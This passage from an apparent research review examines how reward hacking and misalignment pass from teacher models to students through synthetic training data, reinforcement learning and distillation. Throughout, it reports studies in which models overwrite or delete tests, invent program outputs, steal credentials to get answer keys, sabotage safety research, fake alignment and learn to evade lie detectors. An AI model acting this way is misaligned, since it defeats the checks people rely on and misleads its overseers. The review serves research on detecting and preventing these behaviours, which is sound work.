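The training in *Countdown-Code* differs from that of a leading model in ways that could exaggerate the results. The students are small, and SFT and reinforcement learning both use the same puzzle with the same loophole. In a production dataset, 187 hacks might be mixed with millions of examples of many kinds. The standard prompt also asks for edited versions of both files and says that the model will be rewarded only if the test passes. It doesn't forbid changing the test, so a student could take the instructions as permission to do so.

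The researchers acknowledge that their hacks are open and take a single step, whereas an agent might spread a hack over a long task and conceal it. They chose the design because developers have caught models tampering with tests in real training. Their experiment provides evidence about one way this behavior can arise, but it doesn't estimate how often the behavior occurs.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a much larger model, the size of the company's Opus models, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. It learned to cheat, and in simulated security tests it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack. In tests without a clear grader, the trained model seemed well behaved.

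Cheating can therefore spread from training tasks to new situations in large models too. But this model learned from rewards in many flawed environments, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few examples in SFT data would have a similar effect.

The best-documented case of a flaw passing through SFT data in production is the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than its predecessor, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

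This resembles the sequence in *Countdown-Code*, except that the behaviour was a favourite word rather than a cheat, and nobody was filtering for it. OpenAI doesn't report retraining GPT-5.5 without the affected examples, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the SFT data.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show that hacks occur in production training, but not whether they come from model-written data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model trained partly on synthetic data from other models. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to summarise about 1.5 million attempts from the final phase of training, and found some in which the model had edited or deleted tests to pass, invented the output of programs it had not run, or tried to satisfy the grader's presumed criteria. The card gives no rates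 for these behaviours and doesn't separate model-written tasks from others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same mixture of human and synthetic data. After an investigation of four security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

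Some capable teachers would produce far more contamination than o4-mini did. Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, which covered 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Such a fix is correct, so it would pass even hidden tests, and a student trained on these attempts would learn to look up the answer.

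### When models also write the tasks and the checks

Models increasingly write the problems and the tests as well as the solutions, so hacking could compound. A student that learned to cheat could become the next teacher, its hacks could pass tests that another model wrote, and the next student could cheat more. *Veritas* (2026) warns that if the check in a self-improving system has a flaw, the loop optimises for exploiting the flaw instead of for doing the task. None of the experiments described here has measured hacking over several generations, so compounding remains a hypothesis.

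*Countdown-Code* suggests how fast contamination could grow if the trained Qwen2.5-7B became the teacher for the next round. With ordinary sampling, 85 of every 100 attempts would be hacks, and at most 15 would be honest solutions. A filter would have to catch 99.8% of the hacks to bring contamination back down to 1.2%. A judge that caught 89%, the best result Zhong and colleagues found on short programming problems, would leave at least 38% of the data contaminated. If Llama 3.1 8B were the teacher, it would produce almost no hacks.

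Model-written tasks could also add hacks, because many have no honest solution. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a language model built simulated websites for training agents, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%. Suppose an agent honestly solves feasible tasks in 40% of attempts and passes impossible ones by cheating in 2% of attempts. Hacks would then make up about 5% of the successful attempts before the repairs and 0.5% after them. With the same agent and checks, repairing the tasks would reduce contamination from above the level that changed Qwen2.5-7B to below it.

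Attempts to fix faulty tests can introduce new errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a language model write new tests for software tasks whose original tests accepted wrong solutions, and 61.9% of the new tests rejected the known correct fix. A developer who used them unchecked would penalize a model for solving a task correctly. Running each test on a correct solution catches the problem, but a newly invented task may not have a known solution.

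Some model-written checks are much better. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the checks generated by *Veritas* scored 0.79 for agreement with the official verdicts, where 1 is perfect. The best of seven other systems using the same language model scored 0.73. Better tools can therefore improve the checks without a better model, but even the improved checks contain errors for a student to find.

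*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tests a way to stop flaws from accumulating. A model writes tasks and the rubrics for marking them, then tries to cheat each rubric before the student trains on it. If a cheating answer scores higher than an honest one, the model revises the rubric up to twice, and the exploits it finds change how it writes later tasks. Most of the flaws were loose wording or missing penalties for false content. Students with 9 and 27 billion parameters did better on a test of medical answers than students trained in a similar loop without these attacks. The improvement held when a fixed copy of the 9-billion-parameter model played every role except the student. That copy can find only exploits within its own ability, so a student that became much stronger could still discover others.

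Recent results from leading developers are also evidence against the idea that cheating inevitably compounds from one model to the next. Anthropic's models train partly on other models' output, yet Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in only 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's tracker. Developers remove hacks and repair environments between models, so whether cheating compounds depends on how much they miss.

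## Whether reinforcement learning passes on cheating or amplifies it

In *Countdown-Code*, reinforcement learning turned a trace of cheating in the SFT data into cheating on most puzzles. Other researchers have found that RLVR works well even with a faulty check, and that the starting model already gave the wrong answers that training rewards. If reinforcement learning only passes hacks on, a developer who plans to use the trained model as a teacher can estimate the next dataset's contamination rate from the starting model, but if it amplifies the hacks, that estimate could be far too low.

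### Studies that find little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for the whole group of attempts with a fixed probability, the error rate. With clean tests, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 other problems. Its score stayed within 1 point of that at error rates up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped much further at 40%. The results vary between runs, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

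Reversing a whole group's results also reverses the advantage $A$ of every attempt. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A.$$

At an error rate of 20%, 60% of the signal remains and its direction is still correct. Errors in single attempts did more damage than errors that hit whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the model's best score was 0.864 with the first kind and 0.891 with the second. In both cases the errors were new each time, so training never consistently rewarded any particular wrong program.

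Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out in theory when random errors only slow learning down. Let TPR be the share of right answers that a checker accepts, FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. If $b$ is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer, GRPO changes it at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

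where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards. Only $J$ can change the sign. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has $J=0.5$, so wrong answers still become rarer. Below zero, they take over. Qwen2.5-3B had the same turning point when Rad and colleagues trained it to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards.

Real training stops before the slower runs catch up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, lists accuracies of 14.6% and 16.0% for these runs at $J=0.3$, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. The theory also assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. But a hack that the checker always accepts earns as much reward as a true solution, and $J$ doesn't determine which of the two training will favor.

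In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied this persistent kind of error by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems, once with the original tests (about three per problem) and once with about 105 generated tests per problem. After 400 updates, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward than the generated ones. On new problems, the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points, and a difference of more than 0.75 points is unlikely.

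The false positives seem to have come from the starting model. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This measure predicted the problems on which training would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In two other small models, their share did not grow over 800 updates. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among the models' false positives before training as after.

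This is good evidence that models inherit mistakes, but not that they inherit cheating. Zhang searched the rewarded programs for signs of exploits and found none. Only 47.57% of the 2,821 false positives from the first model were definitely wrong programs, and many of the rest failed the larger test set because its tests were faulty. Both versions improved by less than 3 points on new problems, so the training may have been too weak to do much harm.

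### Studies that find amplification

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added loopholes to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one set of runs, any response that contained a chosen word earned the full reward, whatever its answer. The two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, could solve about 20% of the sums at the start. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

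When the models inserted the word, the rest of their solutions changed too. "Certainly" came with a polite opening, followed by mostly correct arithmetic. "python" came with code that the model couldn't run and an invented output. The model had therefore learned to hallucinate its reasoning by exploiting a loophole unrelated to reasoning.

To predict which words do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$ as

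$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the pattern and $A^*$ is the advantage that the exact checker would give. Suppose half of the attempts at a sum are right, so that right attempts have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three of the four attempts with "Certainly" are right, its conditional advantage is 0.5. If all four attempts with "python" are wrong, its conditional advantage is −1.

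Patterns that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. Common patterns with a positive advantage usually stopped progress early, because nearly every attempt soon earned the full reward and the model had nothing left to learn from. Rare patterns with a negative advantage tended to disappear.

The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the models' final performance. Accuracy levelled off when the checker accepted answers within a margin on either side of the true sum. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors, but the models ended up worse. Using the exact checker for one update in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it for one update in two.

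Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. For example, a model can learn to write "python" if that makes the checker err, but it can't control errors that occur at random. In one case they cite, a judge model accepted stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". The distinction between random and triggerable errors explains much of the disagreement, but of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so the conclusion may not hold as well for other models.

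### What would happen if training only filtered

Whether hacking has been amplified depends on what one would expect from the rewards alone. *Wrong the Same Way* takes its baseline from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model. For a single problem, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's and $r(y)$ the reward. The aim is to maximise

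$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible $\pi$, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The quantity $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ must therefore have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

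where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. A hack and a true solution both earn 1, so they get the same factor and the ratio between them stays the same.

Suppose the starting model truly solves a problem in 10% of attempts and hacks it in 2%.

| Model | True solutions | Hacks | Failures | Hacks among accepted attempts |
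|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 2% | 88% | 16.7% |
| Trained with a strong penalty ($\beta=0.5$) | 41.8% | 8.4% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| Trained with a weak penalty ($\beta=0.2$) | 79.4% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 16.7% |

The last column also shows the share of false positives that an outcome filter would leave in the dataset if the starting model were the teacher. In this idealised case, reinforcement learning changes the model in the same way that rejection sampling changes a dataset.

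The table also shows how inheritance can look like amplification. Hacking rises from 2% to 15.9% of all attempts, although the mix of accepted answers stays the same. Pooling several problems has a similar effect, as in the earlier example where extra attempts raised the share of false positives from 8.5% to 21%. Once training makes nearly every attempt pass, hard problems contribute as many accepted attempts as easy ones, and a larger share of theirs are hacks.

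Filtering alone can't explain a collapse, however. True solutions earn the highest reward, so under this formula they never become rarer, but in the experiments with "python" they fell from about 20% of attempts to 0.6%.

In practice, training moves in small steps, often with little or no penalty, which can change the mix of accepted answers. Even on a single problem, ordinary gradient steps favour whichever accepted answer is already more common, so a hack that starts out more common than the true solution tends to increase its lead.

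### How problems affect one another

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem can change its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* studies this effect with 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The model is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, and every answer is a two-digit string. The setup is small enough for the researchers to calculate the probability of each of the 100 possible answers to every problem.

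For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, which left the checker's error rate unchanged. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned to give these wrong answers occasionally through supervised fine-tuning on data in which 3% of the demonstrations were wrong.

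Consider a wrong answer $h$ that a share $u$ of the problems accept, and let $V$ be the model's average reward. Where the checker accepts $h$, its advantage is $1-V$. Where the checker rejects it, the advantage is $-V$. If the model is equally likely to give $h$ on every problem and each update affects all problems alike, the total push on $h$ is proportional to

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

When the average reward $V$ is 0.5, an answer accepted on one problem in 64 gets a push of about −0.48, and an answer accepted on every problem gets +0.5. $V$ rises as the model improves, so training can amplify a wrong answer early on and suppress it later.

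In practice, the model doesn't give $h$ equally often on every problem, so the share of its uses of $h$ that fall on problems where the checker accepts it is roughly what counts. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on 16 of the 64 problems, those 16 accounted for 68% of the probability that the model gave to that answer, rather than the 25% that equal use would give. The formula also covers only one way that problems affect each other, and the researchers found that the others have effects about as large.

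The main measure is the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over the problems. It started at 0.128. After training, it fell to 0.025 when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose to 0.160 when all 64 problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

The first result is clear, but the second is weak evidence of amplification. One of the ten runs that produced the 0.160 ended at 0.56, and the median was 0.11, below the starting value. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also made a large difference.

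| Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, separate wrong answers | Change, one wrong answer for all problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 (main result) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

At every learning rate where training worked, the shared wrong answer did better than the separate ones. Whether either rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate. Giving each problem its own copy of the model almost eliminated the effect of sharing a wrong answer, which is strong evidence that the shared parameters cause it.

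Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point doesn't always protect against cheating. With separate wrong answers, a strong penalty kept the hack fraction at its starting level instead of letting it fall, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The researchers also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to each. The first repair stopped the checker from accepting the shared answer, and the second stopped it from accepting the specific ones, so each removed 64 errors. The model was 38 points more accurate after the first repair than after the second at a learning rate of 0.003, but only 8 points more accurate at 0.001. The training reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer watching it would not have noticed a problem.

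This may explain the conflicting results in larger models. The false positives that Zhang studied are mistakes on particular problems, whereas overwriting the test works on every puzzle in *Countdown-Code*, and the word "python" earned the reward on every sum. But nobody has measured in a real language model how widely the checker accepts the errors that the model repeats. Under the simplest version of this account, Zhang's false positives should also have become rarer, but they didn't.

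### When the teacher supplies the reward

On-policy distillation has no answer check to exploit, but the teacher's score for each token that the student writes is still a proxy reward. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, write the signal for a token $y_t$ as

$$A_t=\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $p_\theta$ the student. A token scores well if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does. They used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base mathematics, then tested both on problems from three years of the AIME.

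| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student learned to write endless, repetitive text that the teacher almost never writes. Even before training, the 10% of the student's attempts with the highest teacher scores were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. A plausible reason is that repetitive text is easy to continue. Both models give the next token a probability close to 1, so $A_t$ is close to zero, whereas on ordinary text the student's tokens score below zero on average.

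With a different pair of models, the teacher gave higher scores to short, correct attempts, and the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But after extra sampling and a manual check, Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained student could solve. In both cases, training made the student produce more of something it could already write, and the teacher's scores determined whether that was good or bad.

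Two changes reduced the damage without replacing the teacher. Ignoring attempts that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of the attempts remained. Starting from a student that had already gone through SFT prevented the collapse and gave an average accuracy of 16.4%, partly because that student was already better. Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, failed in a similar way. The experiments show that a teacher that writes well can still evaluate its student's writing poorly, but they cover only small students and mathematics.

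### Predicting hacking before training

If the outcome depends on so many training details, a developer might want to predict it before paying for a full run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first update at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. They recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The model could hack by writing its own test function in one environment and by storing the answers to visible tests in the other.

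The starting model's hacking rate alone didn't predict the onset. Some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach it. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem changed the timing.

SimHack is a small simulator that stores, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. At each simulated update, it draws attempts from these probabilities and then adjusts the probabilities. It learns from real runs how a rewarded result on one problem changes the probabilities on the others.

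In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight new training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the plans had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Using five real runs of each plan to predict its other runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies so much from run to run.

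They then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems and making more attempts per problem, both common choices, made this happen sooner. More attempts give the model more chances to find a rare hack.

The simulator also identified the problems whose hacks spread most to other problems. In the environment with visible tests, ordinary wrong programs that passed were fairly common at first. Programs that stored the visible answers were rare, but they eventually dominated. *Wrong the Same Way* would predict this, since a bug usually works on one problem while storing the visible answers works on all of them.

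SimHack needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that recognises the hacks, so it can't flag a loophole nobody has noticed. The better problem orders also only delayed hacking, so a developer would still have to stop training before hacking dominated.

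## What passes to the student when the data contains no cheating

A student model can learn to cheat even after every hack has been removed from its training data. This can happen when the reasoning before honest solutions dwells on cheating, or when the data includes articles that only discuss cheating. A student can also pick up some of its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. So training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misbehave.

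### Honest programs with reasoning about cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) made a model hack more by training it only on honest programs. They used simple coding problems, each with a few tests, one of which was incorrect. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but the incorrect test required 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass that test only by treating it as a special case, which counted as a hack.

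GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. The model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and used a model judge to find honest ones. They also read many of the solutions and removed two or three hacks that the judge missed. This left 146 honest solutions. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems and solutions.

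The trained model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, the model hacked less than the original.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. In half of the reasoning paths the model mentioned a test, in 32% it said it intended to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, it wrote that it could add a condition to get around the wrong test, but its program returned the true minimum. The model had these thoughts in response to an instruction in the system prompt, which was removed before training, so the student learns to have them unprompted. Rationalisation in STaR similarly deletes the hint before training.

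If a model hacks only after considering it, its hacking rate is

$$P(\text{hack})=P(\text{consider})\times P(\text{hack}\mid\text{consider}).$$

Training on examples with honest endings should make a model less likely to go through with a hack it considers, but the reasoning in those examples can make it consider hacking more often. Suppose a model considers hacking in 10% of attempts and goes through with it in half of those, so it hacks 5% of the time. If training changes these figures to 40% and 30%, hacking rises to 12%. If the model started at 80% and half instead, the same training result would lower hacking from 40% to 12%.

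The results for other models fit this pattern. After training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the system prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot, hacked less. All three still hacked more than they did after training with the system prompt.

The post says that this training produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. One reader called the comparison uneven because the ordinary training kept the system prompt and so could teach the model to hack only on request. Other readers asked for a version trained on the programs alone, which would show directly whether the reasoning is responsible. The researchers agreed that this test would be informative but had not run it. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why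 leading models hack today.

A filter that reads the reasoning could remove the most suspicious examples. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models, but the post reports no such experiment. Rewriting the reasoning is another possible remedy, also untried here. But many examples give no sign of a problem. Seven of the ten that the researchers sampled at random looked innocent. The damage comes from the difference between the prompt the teacher saw and the prompt the student sees, and a filter can't detect that difference unless the developer has recorded the teacher's prompt.

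### Reversing the change of prompt

Developers can also use the same trick to their advantage. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) have the model write its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, such as an instruction to be honest. They score the answers with the usual imperfect reward. Before updating the model, they replace the prompt with a more permissive one, such as an instruction to lie.

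An honest answer teaches the model to be honest even when the prompt invites a lie. If a dishonest answer earns a high reward, the model learns to lie when told to, which does less harm than learning to lie unprompted.

One experiment used a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons in which an undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. On this scale, lies told without regard to the detector would average

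$$0.3\times2+0.7\times(-1)=-0.1,$$

which is worse than telling the truth. Lying pays only if the model learns which lies the detector misses. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against this reward model and measured a true reward that gave deceptive answers zero. All four versions with a more permissive training prompt earned a higher true reward than ordinary training did.

The method was less useful when the detector caught 95% of lies.

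| Llama-3.1-8B, with the better detector | Deceptive answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| After ordinary training | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| After training with "lie" added to the prompt | 6.0% | 1.71 |

The difference in deception between the last two rows could be due to chance, but ordinary training probably did earn more true reward. A developer who can't tell how reliable the reward is might accept the lower true reward as a precaution.

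Another experiment more closely resembles how a synthetic dataset is made. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each task from *School of Reward Hacks*, and the researchers kept whichever scored best on the flawed measure that the user had described. Fine-tuning on these answers with the original prompts made the model exploit such measures more. Fine-tuning with an added request to overfit to the evaluation criteria made it exploit them less than it had before training. This general request worked better than one that named the specific trick, so a developer may not need to foresee the exact hack. Gaming still increased when the same instruction not to exploit the measure appeared in both the writing prompt and the training prompt.

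The version presented at the 2026 ICML conference adds that the method stopped models from learning to overwrite evaluation functions and from becoming sycophantic. The method can also make a model slightly worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, only about a quarter of the first answers were deceptive, but any answer, including an honest one, could be paired with an instruction to lie, so the model may have learned to ignore the instruction. The researchers suspect that the benefit could fade over long training runs, though they have not seen this happen.

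### Documents that only describe hacking

Training on descriptions of how models behave can also change a model's behavior. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of documents in the style of pretraining text. One collection (149.9 million tokens) described a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other (92.3 million) described a world in which it never does. Neither contained an example of a hack being carried out. They continued pretraining several models on one collection or the other, then tested them on tasks designed to elicit hacking.

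| Training documents | Hacking rate, largest model | Hacking rate, a Haiku model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude often hacks | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude never hacks | 3.5% | 2.9% |

Two models were exceptions. One didn't hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and the smallest didn't hack less after reading that Claude doesn't. Some of the "hacks" were mild, such as using pretentious language when a user asked for sophisticated prose. Overwriting a program's tests was much rarer. After brief training in answer formatting, the Haiku model that had read about hacking tried to overwrite tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model that had read no documents.

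More realistic training afterwards removed the increase in test overwriting and left only slight increases in other kinds of hacking. But good behavior after this training may not last. In an additional experiment, models went through SFT and then reinforcement learning on a task that encouraged hacking. They hardly reasoned about reward after the SFT, but after the reinforcement learning, the models that had read that Claude hacks reasoned about it substantially more than the others. *Countdown-Code* found a similar delay when the SFT data contained actual hacks.

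These results are preliminary, and the models were trained on far more text about reward hacking than they would see in ordinary pretraining. The results still show a weakness of filtering by topic. The two collections used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so a keyword filter would remove the documents that reduced hacking along with those that increased it. A filter for cheating solutions would keep both collections.

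Anthropic later combined such documents with real opportunities to hack, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the model learned about particular hacks from the documents, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks then rewarded it for using them. Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. It sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its trainers' aims, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others emergent misalignment.

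Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with four open models and about 70,000 documents. After training on the documents, the models could describe the hacks but had little tendency to use them. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack without any hint in the prompt, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The broader misbehavior varied by test. In one test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. The models from the four Olmo runs framed the colleague in 15% to 65% of cases, but they misbehaved in at most 15% of cases on each of the other three tests. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B to hack a varied set of coding tasks. The models also hacked on quite different tasks, but they did not become egregiously misaligned.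 So learning to hack doesn't always make a model broadly worse, and it is unclear how much the outcome depends on the documents, the model or the tasks.

### Inoculation prompting

The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's experiment was inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. A hack is then an ordinary response to the prompt, so training on it should be less likely to make the model generally dishonest. Unlike recontextualization, inoculation prompting doesn't require a different prompt when the model writes its answers, so it can work with a finished dataset if the developer edits the prompts.

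The evidence from other models is mixed. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with wrong tests, modelled on *ImpossibleBench*, until it hacked nearly every time. When they trained it with an inoculation prompt, it behaved about as well on other tests as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompts in Olmo 7B, and runs that used them had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two of the tests.

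The misbehavior can also stay hidden until certain prompts trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. Models trained with inoculation prompts seemed fine on standard questions but misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the system prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when the model had written its own training answers or when the data included reasoning.

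Diluting bad examples has a similar weakness. The same researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.5% of standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python text, as in the coding data, the rate was 22.3%. If a filter misses some bad examples, a general safety test may not reveal what the student learned from them. The developer would also need to test with prompts that look like the training data.

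### Documents meant to protect a model

Inoculation prompts have to be present while the model learns to hack. Jose and Stastny asked whether training on documents beforehand could keep a model well behaved even if a later developer trained it on flawed tasks. They generated about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix faulty tests. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text.

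The model seemed to accept the message. It described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did. But when the researchers trained it to hack, it became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

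Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated reward hacking with bad behavior, and that the documents strengthened this link instead of replacing it. To test whether documents could create a new link, they wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as favoring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which judge an action by its results. Training on these documents did not noticeably change the model's answers at first, but once the model learned to hack, it gave many more consequentialist answers. Documents can therefore shape what a model learns later, even when they have no visible effect at first.

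The experiments used one model and one set of tasks, and 200 million tokens is small compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Some of the difference existed before the model learned to hack, because the documents alone made it more willing to blackmail someone in one test. When the researchers left that test out, the model was still more misaligned than the comparison model.

These documents are hard for a developer to catch because they would pass any reasonable review. They contain no cheating, and their message works when it appears in a prompt. Asking the trained model for its opinion would also have given the developer the wrong impression.

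### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from text that has no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. The student is the same model without the system prompt. After training on the lists, it names the cat as its favourite animal more often.

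According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass from teacher to student through code and written reasoning, but not when the two started as different models.

**Why the starting model matters.** Cloud and colleagues argue that when a student copies a teacher that began as the same model, its parameters move in a similar direction to the teacher's. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the shared starting model's outputs on some unrelated prompt respond to small changes in its parameters. The change shifts the teacher's outputs on that prompt by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the new outputs, its parameters change by

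$$\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T,$$

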